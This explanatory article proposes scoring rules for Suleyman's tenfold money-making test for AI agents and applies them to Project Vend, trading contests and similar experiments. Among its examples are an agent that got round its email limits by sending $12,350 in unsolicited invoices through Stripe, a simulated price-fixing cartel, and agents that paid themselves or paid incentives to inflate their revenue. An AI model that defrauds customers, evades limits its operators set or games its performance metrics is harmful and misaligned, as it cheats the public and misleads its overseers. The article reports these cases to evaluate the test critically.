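# Scoring real-money AI shops, traders and fundraisers against the $100,000-to-$1 million test

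## The $100,000-to-$1 million test and the agents it is applied to

The modern Turing test is a proposal to judge an AI system by whether it can turn $100,000 into $1 million. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the chatbot company Inflection AI and is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, proposed it in 2023. The name refers to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that a machine might count as intelligent if people exchanging written messages with it could not tell it from a person. A shorter name for Suleyman's test is the tenfold test.

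Since 2023, people have given real money to AI agents. An agent is a language model (a program that generates text, like the one behind ChatGPT) connected to tools such as email, payments, a browser or a trading account, which it uses over many steps to pursue a goal. Some agents run shops or trade, while others collect donations or hold crypto tokens. Whether any of them has come near passing the $100,000-to-$1 million test depends on what the test requires, and Suleyman has stated it in several slightly inconsistent ways.

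### The 2023 instruction

Suleyman objected that Turing's test measures talk. He told Bloomberg in June 2023 that it reveals nothing about "what the system can do or understand", as Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* reports. The following month, in an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, he summed up his alternative in one instruction, which Information Age's *A new Turing Test should see if AI can make money* quotes: "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", with an investment of $100,000.

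Suleyman described the work the test would involve in an interview with the US radio programme Marketplace, *It's imperative* (2023). The AI would search the internet for what people like and dislike, and invent a product. It would contact a manufacturer, perhaps in China, and negotiate the price and the blueprint. It would arrange drop-shipping, in which the supplier sends each order straight to the customer so the seller holds no stock, then list the product on Amazon or elsewhere and write the marketing. Suleyman said current digital tools could already handle each step, but only with a lot of human help, so he wanted to see one system do the whole chain. He saw the money as a measure rather than the aim, calling the dollar "a unit of measurement of progress".

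Suleyman called a system that could pass this test artificial capable intelligence (ACI). *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a press summary that describes ACI as programs that can set goals and complete complex tasks with minimal human intervention. Suleyman distinguished ACI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more distant prospect of software that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities. According to Information Age, he thought ACI would need three things that chatbots of the time lacked: planning that moves between goals and subgoals, an integrated memory, and up-to-date operational data.

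Suleyman never meant the AI to work entirely alone. In September 2023, when the interviewer in 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* described the test as autonomous operation, Suleyman corrected him, saying he had written "with minor human oversight". A person would have to register the company and manage the bank account. He told Marketplace there would be a little intervention "where there are legal requirements". His essay allows more, since in a passage quoted by Analytics India Magazine, a human would also "approve various points". Signing a bank form doesn't change how the business is run, but a person who approves purchases can stop bad ones and so deserves part of the credit for any profit.

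### The 2026 restatement and the moving forecast

In early January 2026 Suleyman posted a shorter version of the test on X. TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* carries the full text, which includes the question "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, reported the post on 6 January. The new version adds the word "legally" and drops the retail platform and the time limit of a few months. Suleyman also now described ACI as a milestone on the way to AGI.

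His expected date has moved too. In June 2023 he thought an AI would pass within two years, by mid-2025. That September he told 80,000 Hours that the two-year date was "plausible". Business Insider quotes him at Davos in January 2024 as "pretty sure" that the ability would arrive "within the next five years, certainly before the end of the decade". He was describing a milder test there, in which an AI could invent, market, make and sell a product at a profit, with no tenfold return required. Fell (2024), in *3 tech pioneers on the biggest AI breakthroughs*, a World Economic Forum article, describes the same milder test and gives the date loosely as within the next decade. By December 2025 his estimate was back to two years. *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), an unofficial summary of a podcast interview, records him as expecting agents to return ten times a $100,000 investment by about 2027.

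In June 2023, a commenter on the Language Log post guessed that the intelligence Suleyman was after would always be two years in the future. One missed date is weak evidence for "always", but the failure of the 2025 forecast is relevant to judging the 2027 one. Outside forecasters have been more skeptical. *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, "Go make $1 million"* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus that uses the exact 2023 wording, gave a 16.3% chance of a pass before 2030 when 57 people had answered. The figure was 13% with 65 answers, according to the list of similar questions beside Barnett (2020), *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test*.

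### What the versions leave open

| Version | Goal | Market | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, July 2023 (Information Age) | "make $1 million" from $100,000 | a retail web platform | a few months |
| Interview, September 2023 (Marketplace) | make $1 million from $100,000 | a new product on Amazon "or online somewhere" | a few months |
| Davos, January 2024 (Business Insider) | a profit, no sum | a new product | none |
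| Podcast, December 2025 (*Moonshots EP 216*) | ten times $100,000 | none | none |
| Post, January 2026 (TelecomLive) | turn $100,000 into $1 million, legally | none | none |

The largest gap is that "make $1 million" could mean revenue, profit or closing balance. An agent that buys goods for $100,000 and sells them for $100,000 ten times has $1 million in revenue and no profit. If the million is profit, the account has to finish at $1.1 million. If it is the closing balance, the profit is only $900,000. Commentators have picked different readings. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* took the 2023 version to mean $1 million in profit, and Mantic's forecasting question *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* uses net income. The 2026 phrase "turn it into" fits the closing balance best, and the strict rules in "How to score a result" follow that reading.

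The deadline is also uncertain. "A few months" could be three or nine. Nina Schick, an AI commentator, set it at six months when she took up the idea in a 2024 keynote, according to Analytics India Magazine, and the 2026 post gives no limit. A shorter deadline makes the test much harder, because growing tenfold takes a compound gain of about 115% a month over three months, 47% over six months and 21% over a year. Ordinary retail businesses do not grow at such rates for long, though a single hit product might.

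The 2023 and 2026 versions of the test also differ in the markets they allow. In 2023 Suleyman clearly had a merchant in mind. He told a newspaper columnist, whose article Today in the Markets reposted, that the test "requires multiple sub-goals, skills and points of engagement with the world", from market research to logistics and product liability, and the columnist contrasted this with automated trading. The 2026 post does not exclude traders. The word "legally" rules out fraud and theft, but in many places it allows speculation in shares or crypto tokens, or casino gambling. An agent that buys one token and sells it at ten times the price would fail the 2023 instruction but could pass the 2026 one.

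No version of the test specifies who pays for computing. An agent that works around the clock for months sends its model many requests, and each one costs money. If the developer covers the bill, the agent looks more profitable than it would be for someone who had to pay. The omission probably matters less than it did. According to *Moonshots EP 216*, Suleyman's biggest surprise was that the cost of running models had fallen about a hundredfold in two years. But the bill could still determine whether a small shop makes a profit.

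### Most people would fail it

Critics quickly responded in 2023, mainly objecting that the test does not identify intelligence. Hackaday, a site for electronics hobbyists, observed that by this measure most people are not intelligent either. It added that a spreadsheet script that studied mutual funds' past performance could probably pass if the investment had long enough to mature. The Language Log post similarly argued that many capable people would decline to play or would play badly, and that a lawyer might just as reasonably define capability as managing a lawsuit.

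The spreadsheet half of the objection depends on the missing deadline. A commenter in a discussion on the technology site Slashdot, *DeepMind Co-Founder Proposes a New Kind of Turing Test For Chatbots*, estimated that an index fund would take about 25 years to turn $100,000 into $1 million, which implies growth of 9.6% a year. At 10% a year, the fund would reach only roughly $105,000 in six months, so a script that buys it fails under the 2023 wording. The objection matters again when the deadline is short but the program can choose any market, because some crypto tokens rise tenfold in weeks, and a program that only buys and holds one will sometimes appear skilled.

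The half about people is true, and the best reply is to grant it, since the test was never meant to be one that every intelligent being could pass. Kenny Easwaran, commenting under the Language Log post, argued that the test concerns whether a system will by itself make a big difference in the world, since anything that could *reliably* turn $100,000 into a million would soon amass a lot of wealth and power. On this view, a pass is good evidence of ability, but a failure is only weak evidence against it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a capable agent passes once in 20 attempts and an incapable one once in 1,000. A pass then multiplies the odds that the agent is capable by 50 (0.05 divided by 0.001), while a failure barely changes them, multiplying them by about 0.95 (0.95 divided by 0.999).

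The reply only works if incapable agents rarely pass, and gambling breaks that condition. An agent that puts its whole stake on one fair bet paying back ten times the money has a one in ten chance of winning. If ten agents each do this, there is a 65% chance that at least one "passes" without any skill. Hackaday asked how often the AI has to succeed. Mantic's smaller forecasting question, *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*, rules out trading and any activity in which someone could launch many agents and let a few get lucky. Suleyman has not said how many attempts an agent may have, which is one reason the strict rules require an announcement before the start.

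The columnist who interviewed Suleyman worried that tests set by the industry tend to become the goal, and that making a million dollars is a poor goal compared with, say, cutting carbon emissions. Suleyman defended the figure by saying that people grasp it in a split second. Both may be right, but a developer who wants publicity for passing the test has every reason to choose the market where tenfold gains are most common, which is unlikely to be one where an agent has to design a product and deal with a factory.

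### Agents, harnesses and the four groups

The AI money-making stunts of early 2023 lacked most of what makes a system an agent. In March 2023 the writer Jackson Fall gave GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, a $100 budget and the role of entrepreneur, under the name HustleGPT. Its plan, according to Information Age, was to buy a cheap domain name and set up a website of links to eco-friendly products. The model only gave advice, which a person had to act on. AutoGPT, an open-source project from the same period, went further by connecting a language model to the internet and other tools and feeding the model's own plans back to it as new prompts.

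The harness is the software that makes such a connection and supplies the model's data, memory, tools and limits. It works in a loop. The harness sends the model a text listing the current situation (the bank balance, new emails, the stock list) and the available tools. The model returns an action, such as an email to a supplier or an order to sell. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the harness also has to store notes and bring back the relevant ones later. It may cap payments or block certain websites. The harness therefore largely provides two of Suleyman's three requirements for ACI, memory and live data.

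A score applies to a model and its harness together, because the same model may do well with good notes and badly without them. A harness can also contain human judgement. If a developer adds a rule that no trade may risk more than a small share of the account, the developer has made part of the trading strategy, even if nobody touches the system after it starts.

Four groups of agents have handled real money in ways that can be compared with the tenfold test. The shops come closest to what Suleyman described in 2023. They include the vending businesses that Anthropic's language model, Claude, has run in offices, and Andon Market, a street shop that started with $100,000. In live trading contests, organisers give several language models real money to trade with, which would count only under the 2026 wording. The fundraisers work in the AI Village, a public experiment in which several models,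 each with its own computer, have collected money for charity through gifts rather than sales. Crypto agents hold their wealth in digital tokens, and the best known is Truth Terminal, created by the researcher Andy Ayrey. *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, from Metatrends, a newsletter for investors and entrepreneurs, claims that Truth Terminal has already passed the test because its wallet grew from $50,000 to more than $1 million.

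## How to score a result: what to count, what to subtract and how to measure the shortfall

The strict rules are five conditions that a run has to meet before it can pass the tenfold test. Suleyman supplied one condition and part of a second, and the others fill gaps he left. Three measures then score any run, whether or not it met the conditions. For example, a supervised shop that lost money cannot pass, but the size of its loss helps to show how far away a pass is.

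| Condition | What it requires | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful conduct | The million remains after unlawful income and fines come off | Suleyman's 2026 post |
| No interventions | After the start, nobody running the experiment changes a business decision, puts in money or repairs the agent's mistakes | Stricter than Suleyman, who accepted minor oversight |
| All costs charged | Model fees, rent, wages and supervisors' time come off the result, whoever paid them | Added here |
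| Realisable value | The total is cash, plus what buyers would really pay for everything else | Added here, in the spirit of "turn it into" |
| Announcement | The operator publishes the terms before the start | Added here |

### Lawful conduct

Bottleneck Labs, a group that gives AI agents real businesses to run, encountered the legal problem in a small experiment. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how the group gave seven language models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. When one of them, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, reached the sending limits on its email accounts, it switched to issuing invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails customers itself. It billed strangers $12,350 in 50 invoices for code audits they had never ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and voided the invoices, so the agent collected nothing. If the recipients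 had paid a quarter of the total, the agent would have had more than $3,000, ten times its stake.

Billing people for work they did not order is illegal in many countries, but the agent had concluded that the invoices were "a legitimate sales action", so its own opinion is no guide to whether it acted lawfully. Other breaches would be harder to notice because nobody complains. In a simulation described in Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude got rival vending agents to fix prices, and bottled water went up to $3. A real shop that did this would have a healthy bank statement, so checking for lawful conduct means reading the agent's messages as well as its accounts.

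Most small businesses file something late or get a label wrong. The strict rules allow for this, even without a softer rule that ignores small offences, because they deduct unlawful income and fines and then judge what remains. A shop with $1.2 million and a $500 penalty for late paperwork still passes.

### Interventions and hired help

An agent can still pass if people work for it during a run. Mantic's forecasting question sensibly lets the AI employ people or accept volunteers, as long as it makes the final decisions, including whether a designer's work is good enough to use. The owners may do only what the law requires a human to do. Andon Labs, which lets agents run real businesses, has a similar arrangement for its office vending machines. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents decide what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and staff may restock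 the machines or help with orders for a fee when an agent asks. This fee counts as a wage for ordinary labour.

*GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, from Bottleneck Labs, describes a borderline case of human intervention. An agent called Saul, running on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, was trying to promote a health app on a forum for people with irritable bowel syndrome. A bot detector blocked it, so Saul emailed the forum's founder and asked him to post on its behalf, and he agreed. This was not an intervention, because the founder had no part in the experiment and was carrying out Saul's decision. It would have been one if a Bottleneck Labs employee had seen Saul struggling and posted the advertisement unasked.

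Approvals are harder to judge, and the strict rules differ here from Suleyman's 2023 essay, which allowed them. A run survives if a person signs every purchase order unchanged, but not if they refuse one, because refusing is a business decision. The operator must always be free to stop a run that is harming people, as Bottleneck Labs did, but this ends the run, and the score comes from the account as it stood just before.

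One human refusal can be worth the entire stake, if it stops the agent wiring $100,000 to a fraudulent supplier, and nobody can work out afterwards what the account would have held without it. A reader commenting on Hackaday's article also expected most people to cheat by having a human follow the AI's instructions, which is roughly what HustleGPT did. These problems weigh against a decent argument for allowing some refusals. Companies limit what human managers can spend too, and nobody credits a board with a year's profit because it vetoed one bad deal. An agent that made $1 million with three refusals along the way would be remarkable.

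Complete isolation is possible in some markets. *AI-Trader* (2025), a live evaluation of trading agents, gave them no human help and no prepared information during the run. Trading suits this because an order needs no signature or delivery. Shops are harder to isolate. In late 2026 Andon Labs ran *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each set up five online businesses with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for human help, although the rules allowed none. A request alone doesn't make a run supervised, but if a staff member had answered one by fixing the agent's mistake, that run would no longer have been unsupervised.

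### Costs that somebody else pays

Subtracting computing costs can turn a positive final balance negative. The seven agents at Bottleneck Labs began with $2,100 between them and finished with $1,740.20, a loss of 17%. Bottleneck Labs also spent about $2,800 on model fees, and subtracting those leaves a balance of about -$1,060.

The fees also matter with a $100,000 stake. They averaged about $133 per agent per day. At that rate, an agent would spend roughly $24,000 in six months, close to a quarter of the stake.

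*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that fund themselves, gives a break-even condition that can serve as a starting list of costs. Expected revenue has to cover running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. That list is enough for a program with no premises or staff, but a street shop also pays rent and wages, and keeping any agent going usually takes some human effort. The net-value formula in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) has a separate term for oversight, which covers approvals, exceptions and audits. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* likewise includes employee time, human review and rework in the full cost of a task.

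Under the strict rules, a cost counts if a second operator repeating the run would also have to pay it. Model fees count at public prices, even if the operator is an AI company that pays less. So do rent, wages and the hours people spend signing documents, checking orders and answering the agent. The time engineers spend writing the harness does not count, because the next run can use the same software, and neither do the hours a researcher spends reading logs out of scientific interest. Sales tax counts as a debt, because the shop collects it for the state. Income tax is left out so that the same shop gets the same score in Texas and in Germany.

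The score should subtract model fees because the test is about making money, and a business that doesn't pay its largest supplier has not yet shown that it can. Someone who cares only about ability could fairly object that fees fall quickly, so an agent that makes a loss this year might make a profit next year by doing exactly the same things. That is a good reason to publish the result both before and after costs.

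### Value that buyers would really pay

The strict rules count the closing value, which is the account's cash at the end plus what its assets would sell for, minus its debts. Revenue is a worse measure because an agent can inflate it with money that goes out and comes back as sales, without raising the closing value. One of the seven agents at Bottleneck Labs, running on Grok 4.5, paid itself $5, which the company left out of its revenue figure. Saul paid $99.50 for a campaign that gave 50 testers an incentive to buy the app.

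Stock and tokens should be valued at what they would bring in if sold. A shop might hold goods with price tags adding up to $90,000 that a trade buyer would take for $45,000, and the $45,000 is what counts. The gap can be much larger for crypto tokens. Many of them trade against a pool, a program that holds both dollars and tokens and sets the price so that the two amounts multiplied together stay constant. Suppose a pool holds $200,000 and 200,000 tokens, so that the quoted price is $1. An agent with 900,000 tokens has a paper value of $900,000. If it sells them all to the pool, the pool then holds 1.1 million tokens and must keep about $36,000 for the product to stay constant. The agent receives the remaining $164,000 or so, which is 18% of the paper value.

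A looser rule would count the value of the business itself. Founders' fortunes are mostly shares in companies they have not sold, and an agent that had built a brand with steady profits would have made something valuable even if it had little in the bank. Under the strict rules, that value counts only if a buyer has paid or made a binding offer. The operator's own estimate does not count, because the operator would like the agent to pass.

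### Announcing the run

For a run to count, the operator has to publish its terms before the start, including the model and harness, the stake, the kind of business, the closing date and the number of agents to be launched. Suleyman asked for none of this. Publishing the terms is meant to stop an operator from quietly running many agents and presenting only the lucky one, a risk that "Scoring language models in live trading contests" quantifies. A fixed closing date also stops the operator from choosing the day when the account was highest.

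Reporting only the best run has a large effect on a result, even when nobody means to mislead. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* covers a simulated start-up test in which Claude Fable 5's best run turned $1 million into $47.15 million. Only three of the fourteen models finished even their best run above the starting capital, and many went bankrupt. A best run doesn't show what a model usually does. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scored its simulated online shops more fairly, by running each of 18 models five times and keeping the bankrupt runs in the average.

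The strict rules work the same way with real money. If an operator launches several agents, the score is their total result divided by their total stake. Andon Labs published the result of each of its 15 businesses, which makes the score easy to calculate. All 15 lost money, from $18 for the best to $503 for the worst, for a total loss of $2,742. Faisal gives the stake as $1,000 per business, so the group kept about 82 cents of each dollar.

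This condition would exclude some real successes. A person might let an agent run a shop for a year, tell nobody, and find $1 million in the account. With complete records, that would be strong evidence. But an outsider could not know how many other people had tried the same thing and kept quiet about losing. Under the strict rules, the result would therefore get a score but not a pass until someone repeated it in an announced attempt.

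### Three measures

The first measure, the raw multiple, has no corrections in it.

raw multiple = closing value ÷ stake

The earned multiple takes out money that the agent did not make.

earned multiple = (closing value − later gifts − costs paid by others) ÷ stake

The scorer subtracts only gifts that arrive after the start, because earlier gifts are part of the stake. Loans need no correction, because the closing value already deducts debts. Costs that the agent paid from its own account have also already reduced the closing value, so subtracting them would count them twice.

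The third measure compares the actual gain with the gain needed to pass the tenfold test. The 9 is there because growing a stake tenfold means gaining nine times the stake.

share of the required gain = (earned multiple − 1) ÷ 9

Break-even scores 0%, a tenfold return scores 100%, and a loss scores below 0%. The earned multiple is negative when the operator paid more in costs than the agent had left. The seven agents at Bottleneck Labs, for example, had a raw multiple of 0.83 but an earned multiple of about −0.50. An agent that starts with nothing has no multiple, because calculating one would require dividing by zero.

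A score near 0% is hard to interpret because an agent that does nothing keeps its stake and beats any agent that tries and loses money. In Make Me a Million-Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but sold nothing, according to Faisal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the experiment's 12 sales, but it spent heavily on advertising and lost $203 per business. Claude's sales are probably a better clue to which model will pass first than Astra's smaller loss.

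### Tenfold on a small stake and the full $900,000

The formulas give the same share to an agent that turns $300 into $3,000 as to one that turns $100,000 into $1 million. Suleyman's words support judging a result by either the dollar amount or the multiple. In the interview that Metatrends quotes, he asked which model would be first to "make a million dollars", and then whether an agent could "deliver a 10X return on investment". The strict rules require a gain of at least $900,000 from a stake of no more than $100,000. For a smaller stake, a second figure gives the agent's gain as a share of $900,000.

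part of the full gain = (earned multiple − 1) × stake ÷ $900,000

The raw multiple and the share of the $900,000 gain can differ widely. On the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates running a vending business for a year, GPT-6 Astra averages $15,514.70 over five runs. Futurism gives the starting balance as $500, so the raw multiple is about 31, three times the tenfold increase in the test. The gain is about $15,000, or 1.7% of $900,000.

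Returns on a small stake may not scale because good opportunities run out. One vending machine has a limited number of customers, so an agent would need about 60 machines to gain $900,000 at the same rate. At $500 each, they would cost only $30,000 to start, well within a $100,000 stake, but the agent would have to find 60 sites as good as the first, get them all restocked and keep track of everything for a year. Advertising has similar limits. Every sale in Make Me a Million-Bench came through Google Ads, according to Faisal, and a campaign that spends a hundred times more will usually have to reach people who are less interested. In trading, a large order moves the price against the buyer, which hardly matters with $300 but can matter a lot with $100,000 in an obscure token.

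Small stakes can also make an agent look worse than it is. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, the average model bill was $400 per agent, more than each agent's $300 stake. The same bill would be 0.4% of $100,000. A loss on a tiny stake is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do with a large one, especially if fixed costs caused most of the loss. The fairest approach is to test at full size and treat smaller runs as evidence of whether an agent can find customers and avoid disasters.

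### What a deadline implies

For steady growth, the monthly rate an agent needs depends only on the number of months.

monthly growth = 10^(1 ÷ months) − 1

| Deadline | Growth needed each month | $100,000 after one month | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 115% | $215,000 | 27 days |
| 6 months | 47% | $147,000 | 55 days |
| 12 months | 21% | $121,000 | 110 days |

The strict rules let the operator choose a closing date up to 12 months after the start, which is also the limit in Mantic's question. Twelve months is about the longest period that "a few months" can cover, and it still excludes the index fund, which would take 25 years to reach $1 million.

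Compound growth puts most of the gain near the end. An account growing at a steady rate from $100,000 to $1 million holds only $316,000 halfway to the deadline, however long the run, and has made 24% of the required gain. So a run that reaches 24% at its midpoint is on schedule, even with about three-quarters of the money still to make. Real shops do not grow so smoothly. One might spend two months developing a product and then make $225,000 a month for four months.

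Even very short runs are worth comparing with the schedule. The 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench ran for 77 hours. On a six-month schedule, each $1,000 should have become about $1,041 by then, but the average business had about $817. Projecting a short run forward gives absurd results. A 5% gain in 77 hours, compounded for a year, would produce more than 250 times the stake.

### An invented shop, from start to finish

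Suppose an agent opens a shop with a $100,000 stake and runs it for six months. At the end it has $150,000 in the bank and stock that a trade buyer would buy for $45,000, and it owes suppliers $15,000. Its closing value is $150,000 + $45,000 − $15,000 = $180,000, and its raw multiple is 1.8.

Two months in, a fan of the experiment gave the shop $30,000. The operator paid $40,000 of the shop's costs with its own money: $18,000 in rent, $12,000 in model fees and $10,000 for 200 hours of staff time at $50 an hour. The earned multiple is ($180,000 − $30,000 − $40,000) ÷ $100,000 = 1.1, and the share of the required gain is (1.1 − 1) ÷ 9, or 1.1%.

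The agent earned $10,000 of the $900,000 it needed, or 1.1%. The headline would probably have been that an AI shop grew its money by 80% in half a year. That is arithmetically correct and would put the shop 8.9% of the way to a pass, but most of the increase came from the fan and the operator. If the fan was connected with the operator, the gift also breaks the condition on interventions, though this hardly matters when the agent fell so far short.

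### When a figure is missing

Operators often leave out information needed to score a result. Suppose the operator of the invented shop publishes everything except the staff time. The costs it paid are then $30,000 plus an unknown amount. If the staff did nothing, the earned multiple is 1.2. If one person worked on the shop full time for six months, about 1,000 hours, the missing cost is $50,000 and the earned multiple is 0.7. The score is therefore a range from 0.7 to 1.2, or from −3.3% to 2.2% of the required gain. The shop may have made or lost money, but it fell far short of tenfold in either case.

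When a figure is missing, whether it would raise or lower the score matters more than its size. A missing cost or an undisclosed gift can only lower the earned multiple, so leaving it out gives the highest possible score. If that score is below 10, the run has failed whatever the missing amount is. Tokens or stock with an unknown sale price can only raise the multiple, so the score becomes a range, with these assets valued at zero at the bottom and at their paper value at the top. An apparent pass should not count until the bottom of its range is above 10.

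Make Me a Million-Bench gives only an upper limit on the 15 businesses' combined earned multiple, their raw multiple of 0.82, because Andon Labs did not publish the cost of computing, as Faisal notes. The uncertainty is greater for Saul's 24-hour run. Bottleneck Labs reports a starting balance of $350 and a closing balance of $250.50, a raw multiple of 0.72, but its headline loss is $447. The balances account for $99.50 of that loss, and the other $347.50 is probably the bill for the 320.7 million tokens of text that Saul's model read. If so, the earned multiple is −0.28. If the $347.50 includes something the strict rules would not charge, the true multiple is between −0.28 and 0.72.

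## Scoring the vending shops run by Claude in offices

In the Project Vend experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run small shops in offices. It began in early 2025 with a fridge in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office and later spread to New York, London and a newspaper's newsroom. The shops lost money at first, but by the end of the year they were profitable in most weeks. Neither company has published full accounts, so most of the scores are ranges or upper limits.

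### Phase one: a fridge and $1,000

The first shop was a small fridge with some baskets stacked on top and an iPad where customers paid. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, managed it for about a month. According to the part of its instructions printed in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent owned the business, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

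The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its email tool reached only Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee, answered questions for free and, without the agent's knowledge, posed as the wholesalers. Customers paid real money, but the agent's balance was an entry in Andon Labs' database rather than a bank account, as co-founder Axel Backlund explained in *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast.

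The agent was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers. It was worse at setting prices. After an employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It bought many to sell for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

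The agent also handed out discount codes to people who argued for them, and let many others use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days. A 25% discount causes a loss on anything with a markup below a third. A snack that costs the shop $3 and sells for $3.75 brings in $2.81 after the discount.

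Other mistakes cost the shop income. For a while the agent asked customers to pay into an account it had made up on Venmo, a payment app. Someone offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US, and it replied that it would keep the request in mind. The $85 profit would have been 8.5% of its stake. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that staff could get the same drink for free from a fridge beside the shop.

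Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* reports that the shop started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800. ITC.ua, a technology news site, reports a loss of $200. The raw multiple is just under 0.8, and the share of the required gain is at best (0.8 − 1) ÷ 9, or −2.2%. Even with a full twelve months to reach tenfold, a shop growing steadily from $1,000 would need about $1,210 after the first month.

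The earned multiple is probably lower. The agent paid for restocking, but the published accounts do not show who paid for the model or for the hours staff spent answering questions. For illustration, model fees of $10 a day would remove $300 and lower the multiple to 0.5. Even without model fees, 16 hours of unpaid staff time at $50 an hour would use up the remaining $800. The supplier prices are also uncertain because Andon Labs, which operated the shop, was its wholesaler too. If it charged less than an outside firm would have, the shop did worse than it appears.

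There is no sign that the shop broke the law, so the first strict rule it fails is probably the one against interventions. Backlund said on the podcast that staff were always "in the loop" when an agent wanted to make a big purchase. They were lenient, but would refuse something like a $6,000 titanium cube. It is not known whether they refused anything during that first month. The run definitely fails the announcement condition, because Anthropic first announced the shop publicly in June 2025, after the month had ended.

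### Seven machines and $14,000 in sales

By late August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms and used six models to run them. The machines' combined sales were just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. In its safety report that month, Andon Labs concluded that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team".

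The report gives no stakes or closing balances, but total sales put an upper limit on the gain. If all the goods had been free, the seven machines together would have gained about $14,000, which is 1.6% of the $900,000 needed to go from $100,000 to $1 million. The real gain must be far lower, because the agents had to buy what they sold.

The interventions already rule out a pass. They may also have saved the shops from much larger losses, as when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 declared a "Happy Hour". It sold everything for $1, including special orders, and offered one customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of the same credits and corrected the agent's arithmetic when it offered him too little. The agent gave him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell someone a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.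 The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40.

Someone then asked the agent whether the sale made financial sense. The agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. The account held about $1,000 at the time, while the second customer alone still had $48,987 in credit. Because the closing value deducts debts, a run that ended then would have closed at about −$48,000, before counting the Cybertruck.

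Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped keep it on track, whether the reminder came from staff or a friendly customer. Under the strict rules, only a reminder from staff counts as an intervention.

The agents also struggled to budget. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' other co-founder, told The Cognitive Revolution about one that tried to buy five items at roughly $500 each. The payment failed because its account held only about $1,600, so it bought three and kept about $100. Backlund said the models seemed to have no notion of saving money for later. An agent with that habit could lose a $100,000 stake as easily as a $1,000 one, and would have no money left for a better opportunity.

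### Phase two: better tools and an AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase in which the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item in stock, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep records on its customers and collect payment before ordering. Staff also required it to research costs and delivery times before quoting either. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counted this requirement among the changes that helped most.

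The agent also got two AI colleagues. Clothius designed and sold T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. Seymour Cash was the chief executive, responsible for setting sales targets and approving financial decisions. After Seymour Cash arrived, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but the new chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The shop also gave three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits, both of which give up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part. Anthropic suspected that the shop had started making money despite Seymour Cash.

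Seymour Cash may also have been expensive to run. It and Claudius sometimes talked all night, ending up exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Backlund complained in a June 2026 interview with Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, that the two were "just burning tokens", the units of text that AI companies charge for. Under the strict rules, the cost of those conversations would count against the shop.

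The clearest sales figures for this phase come from a message by Seymour Cash, the agent in charge of the finances. Revenue that day was $408.75, which was 208% of the target, so the target must have been about $197. Revenue for the third quarter so far was $2,649.20, or 17.7% of a $15,000 target. Seymour Cash gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, slightly less than the correct figure of $12,350.80.

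Anthropic did not publish the quarter's final total. Seymour Cash's rules banned any price with a margin below 50%. If the shop had followed them and reached its target, it would have made at least $7,500 in the quarter, before staff and model costs. At $7,500 a quarter, going from $100,000 to $1 million would take 30 years.

### How much people still did

Anthropic judged that the three agents "still needed a great deal of human support". Some of this support was delivering goods and stacking shelves, which the strict rules treat as ordinary labour. The rest was getting the agents out of trouble with customers, which counts as intervention.

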